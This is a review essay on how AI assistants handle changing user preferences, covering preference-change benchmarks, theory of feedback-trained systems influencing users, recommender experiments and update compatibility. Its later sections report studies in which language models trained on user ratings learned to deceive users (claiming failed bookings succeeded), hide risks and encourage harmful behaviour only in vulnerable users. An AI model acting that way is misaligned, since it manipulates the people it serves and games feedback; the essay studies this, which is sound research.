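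### How often do life events change preferences?

To set the 15% rate, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. Most of the ratings were about everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowds and exercise. Each time, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated them. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

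The researchers had all six ratings from both surveys for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%), two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points.

Some of that movement must be rating noise, but the researchers did not report how much ratings moved after cancelled events, or how much they vary when nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, random error alone would make 17.5% of events meet the criterion if the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.65 points. About 13% of ratings would then move by three points or more.

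That is a lot of noise, but it is plausible. When the scientists described earlier scored the same research idea twice, their scores changed with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points out of 10, equivalent to 1.3 points on this scale. Noise of that size would produce only about 4% of events, so the answer depends heavily on how carefully people rated.

The published results for other thresholds provide a further check:

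| Minimum movement in two to five of the six ratings | Observed share of events | Expected from equal noise in everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 17.5% (fitted) |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 1.5% |

Equal noise would produce more small movements and fewer large ones than the real data show, where some events came with large shifts and many with little movement. We would expect this pattern if some events changed people's preferences, but a mixture of careful and careless raters could produce a similar one. Comparing events that happened with events that were cancelled would help distinguish these explanations, because careless raters would be just as erratic about both. The data are public, so other researchers could make this comparison.

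Even if every shift was real, the figure may not apply to other users or other preferences. All but one participant reported being between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. A new liking for spicy food is also weak evidence about whether someone who used to want stories now wants a numbered plan.

### What the models did

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

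Scores that low are a result of the filter, which removes questions whose right answer looks attractive without the history. A model that relies on its own idea of a good reply will therefore do worse than chance. This probably helps explain why GPT-5 scored 13.5% while Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 32.5%.

All 25 models had a distractor rate above 25%, with an average of 29.2%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of them. All 25 were also less accurate when the preference had changed, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. That difference is small, given that they got only 27.9% of questions right when the preference had never changed, so most of their errors had a cause other than the change.

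The excess also depends on which language model wrote the questions. The average distractor rate was 38.2% on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the benchmark. So almost all of the excess comes from less than a quarter of the questions. On a set with a looser filter, the rate rose to 54.3%. These figures show that models can keep using outdated preferences, but they don't measure how often assistants do so with real users. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is better evidence, since it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points whichever model wrote the questions.

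The revised paper adds two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, tested on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

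With the full history, 41% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's were the outdated reply. Cutting the history from a median of 117,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 5,300 did not help either model, so finding the right passage was not their main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19).

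Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer that the user's preference has changed. GPT-6 Astra's gain from being told the new preference fits that conclusion, since an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox didn't affect its accuracy. But the same sentence raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, so being told the new preference may account for only part of that model's gain. GPT-6 Astra also still got half the questions wrong after being told the new preference, although it could identify the preference expressed in a single reply 82% of the time. Like the models in Chao and colleagues' tests, it sometimes seems to have had the right information without acting on it.

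Old statements of a preference can also interfere with an explicit update. In *When Context Changes* (2026), accuracy fell from 47.1% to 31.7% as the number of earlier values rose from one to six.

The researchers checked whether people would infer the new preferences from the life events. For each of 60 questions, three people saw the relevant conversation and the earlier preference, then chose which of five values described the user after the event. A majority chose the intended value on 86.7% of the questions. Their task was easier than the models', because they knew which preference was in question and which event mattered. On the 42 questions where all three chose the intended value, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%.

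Many memory systems search past conversations for passages that resemble the current request, which works badly when a preference has changed. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a promotion shares few words with a question about being respected or liked. When Opus 4.5 read ten retrieved messages instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. Giving it the ten most recent messages was no better.

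### Fixed preferences and chains of changes

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a model remembers and applies a preference that never changes. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) paired 3,000 questions with stated preferences and found that, without a reminder, models followed fewer than 10% of the preferences after ten turns of conversation.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also held preferences fixed, but varied the length of the history and how openly users expressed themselves. Models did worse with longer histories and vaguer hints. The paper also warns that models can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question by finding the odd one out. For example, if all three wrong options contain something the user dislikes, a model can pick the one that doesn't. HorizonBench's filter guards against such clues, though it also causes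 the below-chance scores.

PersonaMem-Evo follows a preference through several changes. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who first enjoys intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and then takes light trail walks after recovering. The earlier enthusiasm remains partly relevant, so an assistant that deleted it after the injury would have lost useful information. In HorizonBench, by contrast, a new value replaces the old one.

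The benchmark has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated people, with histories of about 175,000 tokens each. Eight models using a standard memory system averaged 47.3%, ranging from 40.0% for GPT-5.5 to 51.5% for Kimi K2.6. The wrong options don't always include an outdated preference, so the benchmark, unlike HorizonBench, doesn't separately measure how often models choose one. Xu and colleagues also report how often a model answers every question in a chain of related preferences correctly. But the 505 questions form 313 chains, an average of fewer than two questions per chain, so this score is weak evidence of how well a model follows a long series of changes.

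PersonaMem-Evo better distinguishes remembering from inferring. For questions about how a preference had developed, one system's memory contained all the necessary evidence 92.2% of the time, but the system answered only 46.6% correctly. When Xu and colleagues added a log recording each revision to the memory, the reason for it and the previous version, these figures rose to 96.6% and 51.7%. The system had therefore stored the necessary evidence for most of the questions it got wrong.

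Preferences can also expire without a dramatic event, for instance when a holiday ends. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models than most of those in HorizonBench. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired preference in 25.7% of cases when it used a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it used a commercial memory product that retrieves stored facts. Coding agents that searched the user's files, including one running Claude Opus 4.8, relied on an expired preference in 37–40% of cases.

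### The risk of assuming a change

An assistant can also discard a preference too quickly. A new chief executive may still enjoy Socratic discussion, and might find it patronising if an assistant assumed from her job that she no longer did.

Most preferences do not change in any given month. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,554 sustained interests in 30 days of social media data and found that 77% were reinforced, 13% faded and 8% were new. The dataset mixes the activity of about ten similar people to protect their privacy, so these percentages do not describe changes in individuals. Still, they suggest that keeping an old preference is usually the right default.

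Whether to drop a preference depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that it has changed, a the cost of serving an outdated preference and b the cost of dropping one that still holds. The assistant should drop it only if

p · a > (1 − p) · b.

If p is 17.5%, the share of events in the HorizonBench survey that met the criterion, then dropping a preference is justified only if serving an outdated one does at least 4.7 times as much harm as dropping a valid one. That may be true of cycling advice for someone with a broken leg, but it is unlikely for storytelling.

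Benchmarks can encourage systems to update preferences too readily. Every scenario in Chao and colleagues' test contains a real change, so the test doesn't penalize systems for detecting changes that never happened. They also built a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks some as outdated. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the test can't show how many valid memories it would discard in ordinary use. HorizonBench is better in this respect because 41% of its questions concern unchanged preferences. However, it traces every change to a life event, so it does not cover preferences that the assistant itself has altered.

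Some newer designs keep old preferences but label them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. An order for oat milk can then apply to one delivery without affecting the next. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes checking the draft answer as well. A language model looks for facts about the user that would change the advice if they changed, even if the draft never mentions them, and judges whether each is still valid.

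An assistant could also ask the user whether their preferences have changed. The reply would supply the kind of sentence that helped both newer models in HorizonBench. But if the assistant asked after every life event, more than four in five of its questions would, by the survey's criterion, follow events that had not changed the user's preferences.

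## When the system itself changes what its users want

The chief executive lost patience with Socratic questions because of a promotion, but an assistant can also change people's preferences itself. In the formula for S, the system's behaviour has so far affected only q(x), the quality of its answers. If it also affects users' standards r(u) and criteria w(u), its approval rate can rise because the answers improve or because users become easier to satisfy. A measure of present satisfaction counts both as success, and training on it rewards both.

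*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then eats badly but is sincerely satisfied, and her high ratings reflect what she wants now rather than what she originally asked for.

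### A decision process in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a state s, which is the current situation
- an action a, which the system takes
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step.

The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward over a number of steps H, called the horizon.

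Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule now gives the next θ as well as the next situation:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Because the action a_t appears on the right, the system's actions can change how the person evaluates things. Different versions of the person can also score the same step differently, so computing a total reward requires first choosing which version's scores to use.

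Suppose a writing assistant helps a student with two essays. For each essay it can either coach the student or write the essay itself. The student starts out wanting to learn. After the assistant writes an essay, the student prefers to hand the work over, and after coaching, the student wants to learn. These are the student's scores, with invented numbers:

| | Coaching | Writing the essay |
|---|---|---|
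| Student who wants to learn | 6 | 2 |
| Student who wants to hand the work over | 1 | 9 |

The totals for two essays depend on which preferences do the scoring:

| What the assistant does | Initial preferences | Final preferences | Preferences held at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches twice | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coaches, then writes | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Writes, then coaches | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Writes twice | 4 | 18 | 11 |

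The assistant should coach both times if we judge by the student's initial preferences, but write both essays if we judge by the final ones, since the student is by then glad to have been spared the work. If we score each step by the preferences the student holds at the time, coaching narrowly wins, 12 to 11. With a third essay, however, writing every time wins, 20 to 18, because the high scores that follow outweigh the student's early dissatisfaction.

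Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every possible version of the person.

### Why assuming fixed preferences rewards influence

Most training methods assume that there is only one version of the person. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption can reward a system for changing people. Their argument has roughly these steps:

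1. Developers train a system to maximise a total of scores, as if all the scores came from a person whose preferences never change.
2. In reality, each score reflects someone's preferences at a particular moment. The way developers collect scores therefore determines which version of the person counts, whether or not they have thought about it.
3. The system's actions affect which version of the person gives the later scores.
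4. Some versions give higher scores than others to what the system can provide.
5. Training favours whatever raises the total, whether the answers got better or the person became easier to please.
6. So if changing the person raises later scores by more than it costs, training favours changing the person.

The second step connects the theory with existing products. A recommender system trained on clicks uses people's preferences at the moment of each click. When developers train a language model on human ratings, people usually rate an answer after reading it, so the rating already reflects any effect the answer had on them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching real training methods to the theory in this way requires simplifications.

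A developer could avoid the third step by learning a person's preferences once and using them for all later scores. The system then gains nothing from changing the person's preferences, but it may keep the person as they were. If someone initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained this way would encourage those patterns, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the stored preferences might not help, because the chatbot may already have kept the person from changing their mind.

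Carroll and colleagues also prove a version of the argument for a simple case with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy changes the person over a long enough horizon. The theorem assumes each step is scored by the preferences the person holds at the time. It applies only to optimal policies, and a real training run may never find one.

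A shorter horizon prevents some slow forms of influence but encourages others. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so a system recommends it if it optimizes only one step ahead, but not if it optimizes further ahead. A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but ranked videos by the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the data it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, it learns the policy that is best over the long run.

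### Eight answers to whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system, using small invented cases. Three of the cases are especially useful:

- **Bob** does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100.
- **Derek**, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.
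- **Diana** is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

The table shows what the best policy does under each goal.

| Goal | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Diana | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converted | Left alone | Nudged | Permits unwanted influence (Bob) |
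| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry until the last step | Nudged | Permits unwanted influence (Bob, Derek) |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left alone | Permits unwanted influence (Derek) |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left alone | Permits unwanted influence (Derek) |
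| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Too cautious (Diana) |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left alone | Permits unwanted influence (Derek, clickbait) |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Permits unwanted influence if the choice is bad (Derek) |
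| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with doing nothing | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Too cautious (Diana) |

Under real-time reward, the +100 Bob gives at every later step outweighs his first −100 if there are three or more steps, so the best policy is to convert him. Under final reward, converting him is best even if there is only one step, because the total excludes his original objection.

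Derek's case shows that ignoring later preferences does not stop a system from changing them. While he is ambitious, Derek scores a life of poetry highly, so initial reward favours pushing him into it and keeping him there, even though he scores it at −10 per step once he is living it. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious. Using it also means not helping people to develop in ways they would not have managed alone.

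Constrained real-time reward rules out influence by definition, so it can't help anyone who would benefit from changing. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues also propose, allows influence that no version of the person would object to. A policy π has to be at least as good as inaction for every θ that could come about:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when all rewards are scored using θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career. Diana's tired self objects to nudging, so in her case the system does nothing.

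Bob's and Diana's cases have the same mathematical structure and the same scores, so a goal based only on that structure must either draw Bob into conspiracy theories or fail to encourage Diana to exercise. Many people would want to protect Bob and encourage Diana because of what conspiracy theories and exercise do to people, but the model leaves those effects out. It is also debatable whether leaving Diana alone is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable, and find it hard to say whether nudging her would be.

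### Wanted influence, unavoidable influence and authority

People often want others to influence them. They take courses and see therapists to change, and a good argument may change what they want. Carroll and colleagues agree, and designed ParetoUD partly to allow such influence. But a student who hates mathematics now and would later be grateful to have learned it is in the same position as Diana, so ParetoUD would not permit a mathematics lesson if the student's present self objected.

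If the assistant used sound evidence to persuade Alice that her diet was harmless, we might say that it had changed her beliefs but not her preference for health. Carroll and colleagues think that such changes in belief generally should not count as changes in reward. But current methods of learning preferences from behaviour do not separate beliefs from preferences, so the scores could be the same whether the assistant had informed Alice or deceived her.

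Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, suggest judging influence by its effect on the person. In their framework, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less consistent with their values. A change in behaviour alone does not count as harm. This would distinguish honest advice to Alice from false reassurance, but someone still has to decide which of her values are authentic.

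A higher rating may also mean that people have discovered a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their preferences from what they consume. They learn most when they encounter one kind of good at a time, and much less when goods always come bundled in the same way. Whoever controls what people are exposed to can therefore help them discover their tastes or steer their beliefs about those tastes. By this account, a recommender that shows someone jazz for the first time may have taught them about their tastes without changing those tastes.

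A second objection is that every system influences its users, since showing or withholding anything has some effect. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with doing nothing, but it is unclear what "nothing" means for a news feed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They reply that developers need to be more careful where the baseline is hard to define, and that ignoring influence doesn't prevent it. Their reply is a good reason not to assume fixed preferences, but it doesn't give developers a baseline to use.

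Philosophers also dispute which version of a person has authority. A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob's scores are correct, converting him does make his life better. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up and comparing scores from different versions of Bob, which many philosophers reject. In one of their examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence, even though both selves prefer inaction.

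Someone who cares only about total happiness could accept that result, because the influenced self is happier whatever the system does. The example is more persuasive to people who think a system should respect a person's wishes about how it treats them.

Later papers have mostly made these questions more precise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral preferences changed over time, and argues that the right response depends on why the preferences changed. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense when people have reconsidered, but if their answers vary at random, a developer needs a method that tolerates noise. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate.

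*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing AI's influence on how preferences form, instead of trying to match existing preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to populations, and warns that systems strongly aligned with people's past preferences will fit them less and less as their environment changes. Both papers treat how preferences form as part of the problem, but neither removes the need to decide which influences are acceptable.

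### Models of how preferences move

To predict influence, a developer would need to know how a user's preferences θ respond to the system's actions. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into update rules for a recommender system. Each item is a list of numbers v, such as how much sport or comedy it contains, and θ is a list of the same length. The user's rating of an item is the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and θ, plus noise. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast preferences change.

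**Mere exposure** means that people come to like what they encounter often:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(v_t − θ_t)

Each item the system shows moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction, γ, of the way towards that item. If γ is 0.1 and a user with no interest in sport (0) sees only pure sports items (1), their interest reaches 0.65 after ten items.

**Operant conditioning** means that people repeat what turned out well. Here the change depends on surprise, z_t, which is positive if the user's rating is above a weighted average of their past ratings and negative if it is below:

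θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ|z_t|(sgn(z_t)·v_t − θ_t)

The term sgn(z_t) is +1 for a good surprise and −1 for a bad one, so preferences move towards items that are better than expected and away from disappointing ones. (The paper's formula for surprise has the opposite sign, which contradicts its own description.)

**Hedonic adaptation**, the process behind the fading appeal of warm chatbots described earlier, pulls preferences back to a personal baseline b:

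θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(b − θ_t)

This rule doesn't include what the system shows, v_t. If preferences changed only this way, no recommender could influence them, and the problem Carroll and colleagues describe would disappear. Under mere exposure, by contrast, every recommendation has an effect. The choice of model therefore largely determines how much influence a simulation will show.

The psychological evidence for these effects comes mostly from short experiments. In one that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. Neither experiment shows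 how months of recommendations affect preferences. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) similarly criticizes earlier models of changing preferences for lacking evidence that preferences change during the short periods the models cover.

Curmei and colleagues' own results all come from simulations. They compared a standard recommender with one that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. When preferences were fixed, the second recommender did worse. When mere exposure could change preferences, it got higher ratings and showed more varied items, because it kept pushing users towards new tastes. A company that judged the two by engagement and diversity would choose the one that manipulates its users more.

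### Measured influence in recommender systems

The best evidence that a real feed can change people comes from a 2023 randomised experiment on the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

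Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, but such a test can miss influence that has already happened. For the same reason, an operator can't recover a user's original preferences just by removing the system for a while.

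The experiment measured political opinions and found no change in which party people identified with. It also doesn't show that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because converting people raised engagement. Engagement and opinions moved together, as we would expect from Carroll and colleagues' argument, but the feed could have affected each separately.

Other studies give reasons not to treat every change in behaviour as a change in taste. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) followed people on a film recommendation site for over six months, recording what they watched and what they believed about films they had not seen. Much of the recommendations' influence came from the information they gave people about films. Someone who watches a film after learning that it exists may have the same tastes as before.

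The lasting change can also be in the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence, including the categories of content in people's feeds, suggests that the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and matched content to them better. An analyst who saw only the engagement figures might have concluded that the campaign had changed what people wanted.

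Observational data are harder still to interpret. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using "Barrier-to-Exit", a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The barrier rose over time, but the analysis covered only users who had changed preferences according to the same measure. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show with any confidence that the recommendations caused the rise.

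### Language models

For language models, the strongest measured evidence comes from the four-week UK trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues. At the end, people who had talked to the warm, relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on intention to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to the cold versions. Among a separate group who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no significant effect a month later. The demand therefore seems to have come from repeated use, although people were not randomly assigned to the repeated-use and single-conversation groups.

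The warm versions also made people see their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points. Both effects were largest at a moderate level of warmth. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A company that measured demand would count the warm versions as a success, but they had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

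The trial measured stated intentions, so it doesn't show that people later sought out AI companions. The model also didn't learn from participants' ratings, so although Kirk and colleagues showed that a language model can change what people want from AI, they didn't show that training on user feedback produces such models.

Sharma and colleagues studied whether users reward harmful influence. They used an automated classifier to check 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by declaring a user's partner "toxic" or scripting the user's private messages. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

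Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Thumbs-up data may therefore reflect only the harms that users notice. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's values changed over months.

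So far, only simulations have followed the whole process from user feedback to training to influence on users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

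The researchers call this setting unrealistic, and they programmed the simulation to link the harmful choice to the higher rating. In their other settings, the model mostly exploits weaknesses that users already had. For example, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Users could not see the error, so the lie inflated ratings without changing what they wanted.

A more worrying result is that a model can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made just 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% normally. Real users' vulnerabilities are not labelled so clearly, so the experiment may overstate how easily a model could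 find these users. But if it did find them, the problem would be hard to see in an average satisfaction score, because 98% of the ratings would come from people it had treated well and the rest would also be favourable.

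## Updates that break what users have learned to expect

When a chatbot changes what people want, it usually does so over weeks, but a developer can change the chatbot overnight, so that something users had learned about it is no longer true. Someone who has used a coding assistant for a year knows roughly which tasks to give it and which answers to check. Knowing where the assistant fails lets them use it safely even though it is unreliable. An update can make this knowledge outdated even if it improves the assistant on average.

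### Better advice, worse decisions

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to classify 100 invoices a day. The old version gets 80 right, and the accountant has noticed that the 20 it gets wrong are always the foreign ones. The accountant classifies those by hand, without mistakes, and accepts the rest unread, so all 100 end up classified correctly.

The developer then releases a version that gets 85 right. It handles every foreign invoice correctly but makes mistakes on 15 domestic ones. The accountant keeps checking only the foreign invoices, so the 15 new errors get through. The assistant has improved from 80 to 85, but the accountant and the assistant together have fallen from 100 to 85. A score like S is based on each answer separately, so it would rise despite this fall.

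The loss may be temporary. If the accountant works out which domestic invoices are prone to errors, they can get everything right again while checking 15 invoices instead of 20. But the new errors may follow no obvious pattern, or another update may arrive before the accountant finds the pattern.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

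compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The accountant's new version gets 65 of the original 80 invoices right, so its compatibility is 65/80, or about 81%. This is the lowest value possible with these accuracies, because all 15 of the new version's errors are on invoices the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, compatibility would be about 85%. An equally accurate update could have reached 100% by keeping all 80 correct answers and fixing five of the 20 failures.

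The measure counts all new errors equally, whether or not the user was relying on the old version in those cases and whether or not the errors are easy to anticipate.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* has a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), which describes an experiment on this effect. Workers made decisions over 150 rounds with advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced the classifier, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate. Workers did better after the update if the new classifier was compatible with the old one, but worse if it made errors where the old one had been reliable, even though it was more accurate overall. Performance later levelled off again. The task was artificial and the rounds followed one another quickly, so the experiment doesn't show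 how long people would take to adjust at work.

Ordinary training does not protect compatibility. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that retraining on more data made the classifiers more accurate, but sometimes with surprisingly low compatibility. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L(all cases) + λ · L(cases the old version got right)

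Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss L, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. With λ at 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right adds twice as much to the loss as the same mistake elsewhere, so the new version makes fewer of these mistakes but loses some accuracy on other cases. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up by setting λ, and Bansal and colleagues found that they could make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

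Users encounter different cases, so a new error may ruin one person's work and never affect another's. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fitted the penalty for new errors to individual users. On one dataset, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, with gains of 60.5% for one group of users and 3.9% for another.

### What average gains hide in language models

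Language models complicate the measure, because the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. When a right answer turns wrong after an update, the model may have lost an ability, or the change may be due to chance.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this by asking three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change was statistically significant and the share of right answers had moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels at random, 1,000 times over, the procedure found no reliable changes at all, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for these results:

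| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
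| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 looked better on average on all three tests, but one in twelve of the instruction-following tasks had become clearly less reliable. Users who ask a question once before and once after an update can easily miss such a loss. When Xu and Wu randomly drew one of each model's 50 answers to each question, 105 of the 202 reliable losses across all their comparisons showed no change, and ten looked like improvements.

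Whether an update counts as a loss also depends on how the user defines the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points under a scoring rule that allows small differences in format. The update could therefore break a program that needs an exact format but barely affect a person who reads the answers.

Xu and Wu chose tests where the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because a question that every model always gets right can't show improvement or loss. Reliable changes are probably rarer in everyday work, where many requests are easy.

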